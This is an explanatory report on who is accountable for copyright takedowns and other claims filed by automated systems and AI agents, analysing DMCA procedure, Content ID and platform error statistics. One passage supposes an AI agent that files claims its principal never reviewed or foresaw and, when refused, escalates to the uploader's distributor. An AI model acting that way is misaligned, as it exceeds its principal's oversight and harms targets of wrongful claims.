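# Accountability for Legal and Platform Claims Filed by AI Agents

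## How an online enforcement claim works and where software enters

A claim is a formal request that a platform, court or public agency act against someone or grant something. Examples include copyright complaints, lawsuits, benefit applications and consumer disputes. The claimant is the party in whose name the claim is filed, and the target is the party it is directed at. A person once had to write each claim, which limited how many were filed. That limit disappeared first in copyright, where rightsholders have used programs to send complaints in bulk since the 2000s. Language models are now reducing the effort needed for lawsuits and official complaints too. An AI agent, meaning an AI system that uses tools such as a browser or email to carry out a multi-step task with some freedom in how it does so, could take over the entire process.

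The record of copyright claims is by far the largest. These claims are usually made through a takedown notice, a request under section 512 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 that an online service remove material because it infringes copyright. The journalist Van der Sar downloaded Google's raw data and found that its search engine had received such requests against 21.3 billion web addresses by late November 2026, 5.25 billion of them in 2026 (*Google's Frozen DMCA Report Misses 3.4 Billion URLs, Raw Data Shows*).

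### From detection to removal

If a novel turns up on Anna's Archive, a search engine for pirated books, its publisher will probably pay a filing service to find it rather than search by hand. Filing services are companies that find supposed violations and file claims for clients. The biggest is Link-Busters, which reported more than 3.2 billion web addresses to Google in 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”*. These services use programs that crawl the web for matching titles or names and list each match in a notice.

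Section 512(c)(3), as it stands in govinfo's *Title 17*, requires a notice to include, in substance:

1. the physical or electronic signature of someone authorized to act for the rights owner;
2. the name of the copyrighted work, or a representative list if there are several on one site;
3. the material to be removed, with enough information for the service to find it;
4. contact details for the sender;
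5. a statement that the sender believes in good faith that the owner, its agent or the law has not authorized the use;
6. a statement that the information is accurate and, under penalty of perjury, that the sender is authorized to act for the owner.

The sender does not have to attach any evidence, not even proof of ownership. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* confirms that the sender needs neither a copyright registration nor a lawyer. The threat of perjury applies only to the sender's claim to be authorized to act for the copyright owner, so a firm that does represent the publisher but is wrong about the infringement has not committed perjury. A program can fill in every item from a database: a name, a title, an address, two stock sentences and a typed signature. One submission can hold thousands of links. Between early May and late November 2026, Google received 11.9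 million requests containing 3.4 billion links, an average of nearly 290 per request.

Google has no duty to comply with the notice, but doing so can help it qualify for the safe harbor, which protects a service from copyright damages over what its users did. To qualify, the service must remove the material "expeditiously" and meet some other conditions, including having a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers.

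The service risks far more by leaving infringing material up than by removing lawful material. If it leaves infringing material up, it could lose the safe harbor and face a lawsuit. Statutory damages run from $750 to $30,000 for each work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers*, 2026). If it removes lawful material in good faith, section 512(g) shields it from liability to anyone, provided that it follows the statute's steps for notifying its user and handling an objection. Checking claims also takes staff time. If a notice identifies the work, the material and the sender but lacks the required statements, the service must promptly try to get a proper one, or the notice may count as evidence that the service knew of the infringement.

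*The Rise of the Robo Notice*, published in Communications of the ACM in 2015, concluded that once automated notices overwhelmed a service's small legal team, the safest course was to remove everything reported. Some services did that, and others built triage systems that passed only the riskier notices to a person. Google discloses little about its process, but TorrentFreak infers that an algorithm approves requests unless something looks clearly wrong. In 2025 Google removed about 54% of the addresses reported to it and declined to act on about 3%. Most of the remainder were pages not yet in its index, which it blocks in advance, and the rest were repeats.

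In March 2026 the Supreme Court weakened one side of this bargain. *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* concerned an internet provider that kept serving subscribers whom rightsholders had repeatedly flagged for piracy. The Court held that a provider is liable for contributing to its users' infringement only if it induced the infringement or tailored its service to it, so knowing about the infringement is not enough. Justice Sotomayor, who agreed with the result but not the reasoning, warned that internet providers now had little reason to follow the DMCA. The law firm Perkins Coie, in *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers*, expects most services to keep following it anyway, as an extra layer of protection. Google's behavior so far fits that forecast. Of the 3.4 billion addresses that senders reported after early May, Google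 removed 2.18 billion. This is roughly what one would expect, since *Cox* reduced the legal risk of leaving material up without increasing the risk of taking it down.

A service that hosts material for a user must "promptly" tell that user that it has removed the material, but section 512 doesn't require a warning beforehand, so the target may be the last to learn of the claim. The duty to notify covers only material that a service stores for its own subscribers. A search engine can therefore drop a link, keep its immunity and never tell the owner of the page.

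*How an AI Content Mill Put a Real Musician Through Copyright Hell* (Gault, 2026) reports that YouTube took down a video by Samantha Shokin, a writer and musician, in October 2026 after a company called Media Nov Records claimed the copyright. The video was her own 50-second recording of a Bulgarian folk song in the public domain, and it had drawn 125,000 views in four years. Shokin had the original recordings, but she could give her side only after the takedown. She filed two counter-notices, which are sworn statements asking for removed material to be restored, and neither worked.

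### Content ID

Most copyright claims on YouTube come from Content ID, a matching system, rather than from takedown notices. YouTube runs the system under contracts with approved rightsholders, and it goes well beyond what section 512 requires.

A rightsholder in the program delivers reference files, which are copies of its songs, films or broadcasts, along with data on what it owns and in which countries. YouTube computes a digital fingerprint of each file and compares new uploads against the whole collection. When part of an upload matches, the system makes a claim in the rightsholder's name and applies the policy the rightsholder chose in advance, before the video goes public. According to YouTube, a "legacy scan" also checks older uploads, starting with recent and popular ones.

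The claimant can block the video, track its viewing statistics, or "monetize" it, which means running advertisements on it and taking the revenue, sometimes sharing it with the uploader. The choice can differ by country, so the same video may earn money for a claimant in one place and be unavailable in another. According to YouTube's *Learn about Content ID claims*, any active claim blocks a vertical video of one to three minutes, whatever policy the claimant chose. YouTube emails the uploader about a claim. A Content ID claim does not normally put the uploader's account at risk, but a valid removal request leads to a copyright strike, which is what Shokin received.

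Rightsholders choose to monetize the video in more than 90% of Content ID claims, so a person who receives a mistaken claim typically keeps the video online but loses the income from it. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* draws that total from the company's figures. The claims made up 99.48% of all copyright actions on the site and came from only 4,454 rightsholders, an average of about 560,000 each.

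At these volumes, errors lie more in the reference files than in individual claims. YouTube gives the example of a news channel that uploaded a reference file containing public domain footage of a NASA Mars rover, which the channel did not exclusively own. The system then made claims against other channels that had used the footage, including NASA's own, without anyone deciding that NASA had infringed. YouTube says one bad file can affect thousands of videos, which is a reason it restricts access to the system. It also holds back some uncertain matches until a person has reviewed them.

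### Three degrees of automation

Link-Busters' crawler and Content ID are both matching programs. Someone chooses beforehand which titles and sites to search for, or which reference file to compare against, and the program produces the same kind of claim whenever it finds a match. Usually no person looks at the individual claim. But these programs can't develop a new legal theory or take a rejected claim to another institution.

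By contrast, a language model that drafts a claim for a person to send can write to any court or agency about nearly anything, but the claim goes nowhere until someone submits it. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) searched 12 countries for surges in demand on public services that officials or reputable outside sources had attributed to AI, and documented 84. In almost all of them, people had a model generate the text and handled the rest of the process themselves. The human sender is a limited check, though, because someone who needed a model to write a legal complaint may not be able to judge whether it is any good.

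An agent can handle the same range of tasks as a language model and, like a matching program, can file claims without a person sending each one. An agent told to protect a record label's catalogue could search for uses of the music, decide which ones infringe, draft a notice for each, complete the platform's web form, attach documents, track the deadline and argue with anyone who objects. If the platform refused the claim, the agent might write to the uploader's distributor instead. The person who gave the instruction may never see any particular claim and may not have foreseen that kind of claim, whereas a matching program follows a rule that someone wrote down.

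Schmitz and colleagues list the necessary abilities, from operating a browser to handling rejections, and name the technology behind each. They did not yet find agents navigating government websites on their own, but this finding deserves some caution because their volume figures end in 2025 and their method counts only cases where an outsider noticed the AI. People can often recognize chatbot text, but an agent filling in a form under its user's login might look much like the user. The paper's definition of an agent is also broad enough to include consumer chatbots that can search the web. A narrower definition is more useful for questions of responsibility, because a chatbot's user still has to decide to file.

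### Acting first or reviewing first

How much harm a false claim does, and to whom, depends heavily on when somebody first examines it.

Most large platforms act on a claim before the dispute is resolved, so if the claim is wrong, the target bears the loss and the platform loses very little. The video is down or the advertising money is going elsewhere while the target works out what happened. Under section 512, even if a counter-notice succeeds, the material normally stays offline for at least ten business days.

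Courts and most agencies review a claim before they grant anything, so a baseless one should win nothing. The burden falls first on the officials who have to read it and on everyone waiting behind it. Schmitz and colleagues define agentic flooding as a surge in the number or complexity of requests, caused by AI agents, that substantially strains a service. Some German social courts, for instance, had 55% more cases in 2025 than the year before and attributed most of the rise to AI-generated claims. Even sound claims can add to the strain, because they also take time to read. Despite court review, the target of a lawsuit still has to answer it, often through a paid lawyer, or risk losing by default.

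The difference affects who has a reason to fix the problem. A court that receives twice as many bad claims notices within weeks and looks for ways to limit them, but a platform whose algorithm approves twice as many bad notices may hardly be aware of it, because the harm is spread over thousands of strangers.

Many smaller services still have a person read each notice. A 2015 article in Communications of the ACM reports that some of these services said they rejected more than half of the notices. Section 512(h) also lets a rightsholder ask a federal court clerk for a subpoena that forces a service to identify a user. The clerk must issue it if the papers are in proper form, and the statute does not require a judge to first consider whether the copyright complaint has merit.

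### What accountability means

Accountability for a claim depends on who can be identified, who must pay for an error or correct it, and who could have prevented it. In Shokin's case, unlike a simple one, these are not all the same party.

She had the name Media Nov Records, but she found no working phone line and got no reply to her emails. The company's website gives 1996 as its founding year, while Gault reports that it was founded in 2025. Under section 512(c)(3), a takedown notice only has to include contact details good enough for the service to reach the sender, not for the target to do so.

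YouTube could correct the error by restoring the video, but it owes Shokin no damages if it removed the video in good faith and followed the statutory steps. The claimant would owe damages only for a knowing misrepresentation. To prevent the error, Media Nov could have checked what it owned, and YouTube could have asked why such a new company was claiming a video that had been up for years. New companies do buy old rights, so the dates are a reason to ask about the claim but not to refuse it automatically.

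If an AI agent had filed that claim, Shokin would still have seen one name on it, but more parties might have stopped it: the user who gave the instruction, the filing service that ran the agent, and the developer that built the model.

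## How often automated copyright claims are wrong

In 2020 WordPress.com rejected 83% of the takedown notices it received, Reddit 27%, Google about 10% and Bing less than 0.5%, according to TorrentFreak's *WordPress Rejected 83% of all DMCA Takedown Notices Last Year*. Much of the gap probably comes from how closely each service checks notices, since senders are unlikely to have been more than 150 times as careless with WordPress.com as with Bing. Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, has people read every notice and reject any that doesn't meet the DMCA's requirements, whereas Google seems to leave most approvals to software.

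A rejection rate is a poor guide to the error rate, the share of claims that are wrong on the facts or the law, whatever the claimant intended. It is an even worse guide to the abuse rate, the share of claims that the claimant knows to be false or files for a purpose the process does not serve. A claim from a program that mistakes one film for another counts only toward the error rate, while a claim from a business that pretends to own a critic's video to get it removed counts toward both.

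The error rate also depends on what is counted. If a notice lists 1,000 links and ten of them are wrong, the error rate is 1% by links and 100% by notices. Automattic counts notices and Google counts links. YouTube counts videos for removal requests but claims for Content ID, where one video can receive several claims.

### Checking requests by hand

To measure errors directly, researchers have to open the links and compare what is there with the work named in the notice. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) did this for a random sample of requests from Lumen, a public archive to which Google and a few other companies send copies of the notices they receive. For May to October 2013, Lumen held 288,675 notices containing 108,331,663 requests, each usually for a single link. Google's web search had received 99.8% of them. The sample contained 1,826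 requests, all apparently automated, and a team of Berkeley law students examined each one using a detailed handbook.

In 4.2% of the requests, the link did not lead to the work the sender had named. Scaled up, this comes to about 4.5 million requests in six months. Many of the mistakes seem to come from loose keywords. BPI, the British record industry's trade body, reported a copy of the film *The House of Usher* as an infringement of the singer Usher's work. A filing service working for HBO reported an episode of *New Girl* as a copy of the series *Girls*. In a request meant to protect the talk show *Real Time with Bill Maher*, the same service reported the 280th page of search results for "real estate agent".

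A claim that misidentifies the copyrighted work is false as written, but the material it targets can still be unlawful. The *House of Usher* file may well have been pirated, though not from BPI's members. In another case, a filing service named Paramount's *An Officer and a Gentleman* but supplied a link to *Anchorman*, which Paramount also owns.

In the study's best-known finding, 28.4% of requests had less clear-cut problems that made their validity questionable. The main categories, listed below, add up to slightly more than this total because some requests had several problems.

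| Problem | Share of requests | What it implies about the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The link led to a different work | 4.2% | False as written, though the material may infringe something else |
| Doubts about the notice requirements, chiefly whether the sender had identified the work or the material well enough | 15.4% | Possibly correct but badly documented |
| Possible fair use, the US defense that permits some unlicensed copying, for criticism or parody for example | 7.3% | Depends on a legal analysis of each case |
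| A complaint about something other than copyright | 2.3% | Wrong procedure, whatever the merits |

The wrong-work figure is probably too low. In 26% of cases the reviewers could not examine the material, usually because it had disappeared, and they gave the sender the benefit of the doubt. If mismatches could be found only in the other 74%, the rate there was about 5.7%. That rate may not apply to the pages that had disappeared, which may have held pirate copies more often than the others. Google also left repeat requests and some of the notices it had refused out of what it sent to Lumen.

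Some senders had clearly stopped checking what their programs were doing. Urban and colleagues looked for requests aimed at four file-sharing sites that had closed in 2012 and found 57,555 from one filing service, MarkMonitor/DtecNet. These requests harmed nobody because the pages no longer worked, but a sender that doesn't notice that a whole site has closed is unlikely to catch a mistake about a single page.

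### Objections to the 28% figure

Copyright advocates criticized the study soon after it appeared. Madigan and Hartline (2016), in *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Notice and Takedown Debate*, objected that it sampled only 1,826 of 108 million requests. Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* accepted that a sample this size could work but warned that the results might be off by as much as 7 million requests.

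The precision of a random sample depends on how many items it contains and hardly at all on the size of the population, so the first complaint fails. The 7 million is a misreading. Urban and colleagues put the number of wrong-work requests between 2 million and 7 million, which makes 7 million the top of the range and not the size of the possible error. Even that range is wider than it needs to be, because they used a margin suited to a share near 50%. For a share of 4.2%, the usual formula gives

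1.96 × √(0.042 × 0.958 / 1,826) ≈ 0.009,

or about 0.9 percentage points either way. That puts the total between roughly 3.5 million and 5.5 million.

Madigan and Hartline also suspected that the authors had selected interesting notices, because the paper mentions building "tranches" of requests. The paper's description of its method doesn't support this. The software could draw at random from either the whole archive or a chosen part of it, and the 1,826 requests came from the whole archive. The main chosen part was a separate sample of requests to Google's image search.

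Their complaint that the data came almost entirely from Google is much stronger, and the authors concede it. About 70% of the sampled requests pointed to torrent or file-search sites, where piracy is common. Social media accounted for 0.5% and personal websites and blogs for 0.3%, together about 15 requests. The sample therefore can't be used to estimate how often automated notices target ordinary people's posts.

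The critics are also right about the word "questionable", which covers clerical slips, debatable legal points and plain mistakes. Nova Southeastern University complained that the study did not distinguish between a notice with bad information and an abusive one. It also objected that the reviewers had treated mashups, remixes and cover versions as leaning toward fair use without working through the legal test. Covers normally need a license, so this objection has some merit. Excluding the fair use and documentation categories leaves the 4.2% of requests that named the wrong work and the 2.3% that had nothing to do with copyright, so a strict error rate is between 4% and 7%. The 28% is better read as the share of requests that a person should have reviewed before anyone acted on them.

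Google was removing 97.5% of the links that senders reported, but this is weak evidence that the claims were correct, because Google has a legal incentive to remove links. Critics took the rate as evidence that the notices were mostly sound, and they have a point about the documentation category, because Google could evidently find the links. But even if every request Google refused was questionable, it would still have granted at least nine in ten of the questionable requests and at least 40% of those that named the wrong work, assuming that its overall rate applied to the sample. Joe Karaganis, who co-wrote the study, similarly said in TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are “Questionable”* that Google "probably over removes content".

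Google helped pay for the study and had an interest in showing that rightsholders send bad notices. The Nova Southeastern critic, whose headline was about the funding, still had "no doubt" that Google did not direct the work or review the results before publication.

### Human senders did worse

Urban and colleagues examined a separate random sample of 1,732 takedown requests sent to Google's image search. Individuals and small businesses sent most of these, without detection software, and typically targeted social media, blogs and personal sites. The reviewers found serious questions about 70.2% of the requests.

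One woman in Sweden had sent 52.9% of the sampled requests. She was complaining of defamation and harassment, which a copyright notice cannot address, so all of her requests were probably invalid. Without them, the questionable share falls from 70.2% to 36.8%, which is a better guide to how the typical sender behaved. The 70.2% still accurately describes what Google received, because a sample of this size implies that she really had sent around 17,000 of the roughly 32,500 image search requests in the archive. A new sample would therefore have given much the same result, although Nova Southeastern University argued that the researchers should have recognized a bad sample and drawn another.

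Karaganis told TorrentFreak that human senders were "even worse on average" than automated ones. The comparison is limited because the two groups were doing different jobs and were not tested on the same set of pages. A program that reports links on a torrent site will usually be right even if it is crude, while a photographer complaining about a blog is more likely to run into fair use or a dispute over ownership.

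An older study suggests that bad notices predate automation. Urban and Quilter coded 876 notices from 2002 to 2005, when people still wrote most of them individually. They found serious questions about the copyright claim in 31%, and nearly 10% failed the statutory requirements. Their categories differ from those of the later study, so comparing the two can't show whether accuracy rose or fell.

Automation clearly increased the number of questionable requests. Of the image search requests, 70.2% were questionable, or about 23,000. The mostly automated requests to web search had a much lower rate but included about 30 million questionable ones. Karaganis thought this volume caused the real damage, because it meant that neither senders nor recipients looked at the pages any more.

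### Google Search since 2013

Google Search handled more than 5 billion requests in 2025, or over 14 million a day, which is about 23 times the pace of 2013. The outcomes that TorrentFreak reports allow at least three different "failure rates":

- Google took no action on about 3% of the links, or some 150 million, generally because it had spotted a problem.
- About 35% of the links were not in Google's index and another 8% repeated earlier requests. Leaving these out, Google declined to act on about 5% of the rest.
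- About 46% of the links did not lead to the removal of anything from the search results.

None of these figures is the error rate, and the 46% is the least useful because it consists mainly of the more than 1.7 billion links that Google had never indexed. Filing services often report a pirate site's new addresses before Google finds them, and their programs sometimes predict what an address will be. Such requests may be premature or pointless, but they usually don't target an innocent party. However, Google has no copy of the page to compare with the claim when it adds the address to its blocklist.

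The 3% figure covers only the mistakes Google caught. Senders have wrongly reported Wikipedia entries, *New York Times* articles, dictionaries and government websites, and TorrentFreak finds that Google is good at spotting such errors when the site is well known. A wrong claim against an obscure blog is more likely to get through, and it then counts as a successful removal.

Google's totals also depend heavily on Link-Busters, which sent well over half of the 2025 requests. Rivendell, the second-largest sender, sent about 420 million. TorrentFreak says Link-Busters has a good record because it targets a narrow group of problem sites, mostly shadow libraries, which offer pirated books. In 2013, however, Urban and colleagues found that Link-Busters was among the services still reporting dead sites. If Link-Busters moved into a field where lawful and pirated copies are harder to tell apart,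 the error rate for all of Google Search could rise sharply even if every other sender stayed the same.

For the same reason, applying the 4.2% error rate from 2013 to today's 5 billion requests would not give a reliable count of errors. The music industry accounted for 44% of the earlier requests and book publishers for about 4%, whereas a book publishers' contractor now dominates.

### What AI changed at WordPress.com

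Automattic believes AI has made the problem worse. Its *Transparency Report Update* (2026) describes outside monitoring firms that use AI to send notices in bulk, "almost certainly to maximize revenue". WordPress.com rejected 86% of the notices it received in the second half of 2025, though that figure is less striking when compared with earlier years.

| Period | Notices received | Share rejected |
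|---|---|---|
| 2014–2019 | about 74,800 | about 67% |
| 2020 | 18,594 | 83% |
| July–December 2024 | 2,016 | about 84% |
| July–December 2025 | 2,431 | 86% |

The first row is approximate because it comes from subtracting the 2020 figures from the running totals TorrentFreak gave at the time. The large rise in the rejection rate had happened by 2020, two years before ChatGPT came out. Over the next five years, the rate rose only three points and the number of notices fell steeply, although the counts may not cover exactly the same services.

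In 2020 an Automattic employee, Stephen Blythe, blamed the rise in rejected notices mainly on automated ones. He said many were duplicates, concerned material that was already gone or that the company didn't host, or failed to identify the material accurately. In its *Transparency Report Update* (2025), which covers late 2024, Automattic complained of "mass takedown spam". Like some of the earlier automated notices, the AI-generated notices of late 2025 were about content that did not exist on Automattic's services.

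The last two rows do suggest that something changed. WordPress.com received 415 more notices in late 2025 than a year earlier, but the number that led to any removal rose by only about 20, from roughly 320 to 340. Automattic rejected almost all of the additional notices. One filing service, Enforcity, sent 838 unusable reports in that period, and if all of them are in the total, the rejection rate for everyone else was about 79%, lower than the year before. So AI may have let a few careless senders repeat an old mistake with less effort, without making the typical notice any worse. Even this conclusion is tentative, because Automattic does not explain how it recognized the notices as AI-generated.

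The 86% figure also doesn't mean that 86% of the accusations were false. For late 2024, Automattic classed 75% of notices as incomplete and 8% as abusive. The incomplete group contains every notice that lacked something the law requires, as well as duplicates, and a duplicate of a valid notice accuses nobody falsely. The abusive group includes false claims of ownership, but also notices against fair use and against material that copyright doesn't protect, so some of the senders may have made an honest mistake. Its monthly share ranged from 4% to 11% within half a year, on only 300 to 370 notices a month.

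A larger number of reports doesn't always mean that a larger share is rejected. Cloudflare's *Transparency Report* shows that the internet infrastructure company acted on 1,394 of 11,508 copyright reports in late 2024, or 12%. In the first half of 2025 it received nearly eleven times as many and acted on 54,357 of 124,872, or 44%. As at WordPress.com, the reasons for refusal included incomplete reports and material that the company had already dealt with. A rise this large within six months is more likely to come from a change in who was reporting, or in how Cloudflare handled reports, than from a general improvement in accuracy.

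### YouTube

YouTube is unusual in publishing an estimate of abuse. Any copyright owner can use a public webform to ask YouTube to remove a video. TorrentFreak reports that in 2025, YouTube's reviewers judged more than 6% of these requests to be "a likely false assertion of copyright ownership". Uploaders filed about 267,000 counter-notices that year, equal to 9.9% of webform removals, which implies about 2.7 million removals. At that scale, 6% is at least 160,000 videos.

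YouTube distinguishes abusive removal requests from invalid ones, in which the sender misunderstands copyright or leaves out necessary information. Of the videos reported through the webform in the second half of 2023, it classed 6.17% as targets of abuse and 6.48% as subjects of invalid requests. It declined to remove another 0.42% because an exception such as fair use might apply, and removed 86.3%. Typical abusers included people posing as a celebrity or a large company, businesses trying to silence criticism, and "backdaters" who pretend to have made a video first.

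Anyone can use YouTube's webform, so AI-written claims, which take little effort to produce, should show up there first. But the webform's abuse rate was "over 6%" in late 2023 and "more than 6%" in 2025. The rounding could hide a modest rise, and the rate covers only the false claims that YouTube's reviewers recognized. A false claim that convinces them counts as an ordinary removal, so a language model that made false claims more persuasive could lower the published rate. YouTube limits access to its other copyright tools, which had an attempted abuse rate less than a tenth as high.

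For Content ID, YouTube publishes no error rate, only the number of disputes. In 2025 the system made 2,502,941,368 claims, up 14% from the year before. Uploaders disputed 12,840,608 of these, or 0.51%, and 67.42% of the disputes ended in the uploader's favor. Multiplying these together gives

2,502,941,368 × 0.513% × 67.42% ≈ 8.66 million.

About one claim in 290 was lifted. That is a large number of people, but the number of wrongful claims could be well above or well below the number lifted.

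This figure may be too high because YouTube counts a dispute as a win for the uploader if the claimant doesn't respond. YouTube doesn't decide who is right at this stage, and the claimant has 30 days to release or reinstate the claim before it lapses. Some claimants presumably stay silent because they know they are wrong, and others because a video with a few hundred views isn't worth disputing. YouTube does not report how many wins come from silence. Berkowitz (2023) followed 29 disputed claims and found that claimants explicitly released eight, while the other 21 lapsed. If the same proportions held across YouTube, claimants would have explicitly released only about 2.4 million claims in 2025. Twenty-nine cases are far too few for a reliable estimate, but they show how much the figure could depend on lapses.

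The figure of 8.66 million may also be too low. Claimants were judging their own claims when they rejected the other 4.2 million or so disputes. Some of those rejections were mistaken, and uploaders who appealed usually won. When YouTube finds a faulty reference file, it also removes the file and releases every claim that came from it, whether or not an uploader had complained. And an uploader who cuts the claimed music out of a video has not disputed the claim, even if it was baseless.

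The largest unknown is how many of the 2.49 billion undisputed claims were wrong. An error rate of 1% would add nearly 25 million errors, almost three times the number of successful disputes, while a rate of 0.1% would add about 2.5 million. The dispute figures cannot distinguish between these possibilities, because an uploader who accepts a correct claim looks the same in the data as one who gives up on fighting a false one.

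The same numbers have therefore supported opposite conclusions. YouTube presents the low dispute rate and high success rate as evidence that mistakes are rare and uploaders have real recourse. When YouTube released its first such report in 2021, Wolters Kluwer's *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report* took the figures as evidence that "overblocking is real". The successful disputes show that wrongful claims occur in large numbers, even if many of the claims that lapsed were sound, but they don't show that wrongful claims are rare among all claims.

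Outside researchers can find wrong claims that nobody disputes by uploading music whose ownership they already know. In *Out of Tune?*, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert describe an audit of this kind that used several thousand private videos. They found the technology advanced and looked for weaknesses in the institutional arrangements around it. This fits the Mars rover footage case, where a more accurate matching program would have made the same false claims.

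## Why most wrongful removals are never contested

The contest rate, the share of claims that the target formally disputes, was about 0.5% for Content ID in 2025 and 9.9% for removals through YouTube's public webform. Either few of these claims are wrong, or many people who receive a wrong one let it stand. The second explanation is plausible because US copyright law requires much more of a person who objects to a claim than of the person who made it.

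### Notice and counter-notice

The table below sets a takedown notice beside a counter-notice under section 512(g), following the U.S. Copyright Office's account of the two documents.

| | Takedown notice | Counter-notice |
|---|---|---|
| Stated under penalty of perjury | The sender may act for the copyright owner | The target believes in good faith that the removal was a mistake or a misidentification |
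| Stated without that penalty | The sender believes in good faith that the use is unauthorized, and the information is accurate | Nothing about the merits |
| Civil liability for a knowing falsehood | Damages, costs and attorneys' fees | The same |
| Personal details | Contact information | Name, address and telephone number |
| Consent to a lawsuit | None | Yes, in federal court, with a promise to accept court papers from the claimant |
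| When the service acts | "Expeditiously" | After 10 to 14 business days, unless the claimant sues first |

The sender of a takedown notice swears under penalty of perjury only to having authority to act for the owner. The clause is easy to misread because the same sentence also promises accuracy. In the text that Digital Law Online reproduces, the words "under penalty of perjury" come after that promise and don't cover it. A filing service with a real client therefore swears to nothing about the infringement, while the person whose video it reported has to swear to a good-faith belief about the point in dispute. An honest mistake about infringement isn't perjury for either side, but the phrase may still worry someone who sees it on a web form.

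By signing, the target also agrees in advance to where they can be sued. Someone in the US accepts the federal court for their own district, and someone abroad accepts any district where the service may be found. A German YouTuber, for example, would probably have to accept a court in California. The claimant makes no similar commitment, so a target who wanted to sue a foreign claimant might first have to find a court with jurisdiction over it.

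If the claimant sues within the ten business days, the service leaves the material offline. According to YouTube's *Respond to a counter notification*, a claim before the Copyright Claims Board also counts. The Board is a voluntary small-claims body for copyright disputes worth up to $30,000. A claimant can thus keep a video down while a case is pending, before anyone has judged its merits.

Claimants dislike this timetable too. Kupferschmid (2020), who heads the Copyright Alliance, a rightsholders' group, told a US Senate subcommittee in *Statement of Keith Kupferschmid* that even large copyright owners find the deadline almost impossible to meet. The owner of a US work must register it before suing, and in 2019 the Supreme Court held that registration happens only when the Copyright Office has acted on the application, which can take months. An owner who hasn't registered by the time a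 counter-notice arrives will usually miss the deadline, however strong the claim.

### YouTube's four stages

For Content ID claims, YouTube puts two stages of its own before the statutory procedure:

1. **Dispute.** The uploader objects, and the claimant has 30 days to release the claim or reinstate it. If the claimant does nothing, the claim lapses.
2. **Appeal.** If the claimant reinstates the claim, the uploader can appeal. The claimant then has seven days and can no longer simply reinstate. It has to release the claim, let it lapse or send a removal request.
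3. **Removal request.** This is a formal takedown notice. If it is valid, YouTube removes the video and puts a copyright strike on the channel. The claimant can schedule the removal for seven days later, which gives the uploader time to avoid the strike by cancelling the appeal or deleting the video.
4. **Counter-notice.** If YouTube accepts it, the claimant has ten business days to show that it has taken legal action.

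The claimant rules on its own claim at the first two stages of a dispute. Users in the EU can also take the dispute to an independent body. Since September 2022, some uploaders whose videos are blocked have been able to go straight to an appeal.

YouTube's report for late 2023 gives a count for every stage, and TorrentFreak's summary of the 2025 report updates several of them.

| Outcome | July–December 2023 | 2025 |
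|---|---|---|
| Disputes that the uploader lost | 1,405,147 | about 4.2 million |
| Lost disputes that the uploader appealed | 6.0% | – |
| Appeals that the uploader won | 54.3% | 75% |
| Removals after a failed appeal | 13,486 | – |
| Claims that reached the last stage | 2,996 | 10,698 |
| Share of those that led to a lawsuit | under 1% | under 1% |

In 2025, about one Content ID claim in 234,000 reached the last stage, 10,698 in all, and at most 106 of them led to a lawsuit. TorrentFreak describes the 10,698 as cases in which YouTube restores the video unless the claimant sues. That probably overstates how far they got, because the equivalent figure in the 2023 report counts all the counter-notices that uploaders submitted, including those YouTube never passed on. Across all its removal tools in that half-year, YouTube forwarded 21.4% of counter-notices to the claimant and refused 75.8%,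 because they either left out something the law requires or didn't explain the uploader's right to the material. If it treated the 10,698 the same way, only about 2,300 claimants had to choose between suing and giving up, and as many as 4.6% of them may have sued. That share is still small, but it is a better guide than the 1% for a target weighing the risk of a lawsuit.

The largest number of objectors give up earlier, after losing a dispute. In late 2023, 94% of uploaders who lost a dispute did not appeal, even though most appeals succeeded. The people who appealed probably had better cases, so the rest would probably have won less often. But even if they had won only a tenth as often, their appeals would have overturned another 72,000 claims in six months.

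Few of the remaining uploaders completed the process. About 84% of failed appeals ended with the uploader cancelling the appeal or deleting the video, and 78% of the uploaders whose videos YouTube removed sent no counter-notice. The share who sent none was even higher when YouTube began publishing these figures. Plagiarism Today's *7 Takeaways from YouTube's Copyright Transparency Report* reports that 38,864 removals followed a rejected appeal in the first half of 2021, and uploaders sent counter-notices for only 8.9% of them.

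### What the target stands to lose

An uploader who disputes a claim risks little, because claimants very rarely respond to a dispute with a removal request. An appeal is riskier because, according to YouTube's *Appeal a Content ID claim*, a claimant who rejects the appeal can request removal, and a valid request results in a strike.

Suppose an uploader could recover $50 in advertising money by appealing a claim, and has a 90% chance of winning. Her expected gain is $45. If losing would mean a strike, and she thinks a strike would do $500 of damage to her channel, the 10% risk has an expected cost of $50. She does better to let the claim stand, even though she is very probably right. These figures are invented, but the stakes are unequal in practice because a claim concerns one video, while strikes can end a whole channel.

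The digital rights group EFF reports that creators feel pressured not to dispute Content ID claims for this reason, and that people who make videos for a living have no comparable platform to move to. EFF campaigns on the issue, so it isn't a neutral source. Still, objections fall steeply between dispute and appeal, as one would expect if creators feared strikes. But they would also fall if a rejected dispute persuaded many creators that they were wrong, so we can't tell from the figures alone how much the fear matters.

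Many claims are worth too little to dispute. The video usually stays up, and an uploader who was earning nothing from it loses no income. Even a professional may decide that a few dollars don't justify a wait of up to 30 days. YouTube holds the advertising money during a dispute and pays it to whichever side wins, so the uploader of a monetized video mainly has to wait for the money. Delay does much more harm when YouTube has blocked or removed the video, because commentary on this week's news may be worthless by the time it returns.

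A counter-notice also discloses the target's address. YouTube's *Submit a copyright counter notification* says the law requires it to share the document with the claimant, and suggests that anyone worried about personal information have a representative, such as an attorney, file it. Keeping the address private therefore means paying a lawyer. For someone who has criticized a business or is hiding from a former partner, the claimant may be the last person who should have that address. Claimants face a similar problem. Kupferschmid said some members of the Copyright Alliance had received threats of injury or death after services disclosed their details.

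YouTube also gives uploaders easier ways to clear a claim than disputing it. They can cut the claimed passage or replace the music, and since November 2026 the replacement can be AI-generated. *YouTube gives creators 4 AI tracks to clear music copyright claims* (Rijo, 2026) reports that creators outside the European Economic Area can swap a claimed song for one of four generated instrumentals. This clears the claim whether or not it was valid, and the claim appears in the statistics as undisputed.

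### An audit with music of known ownership

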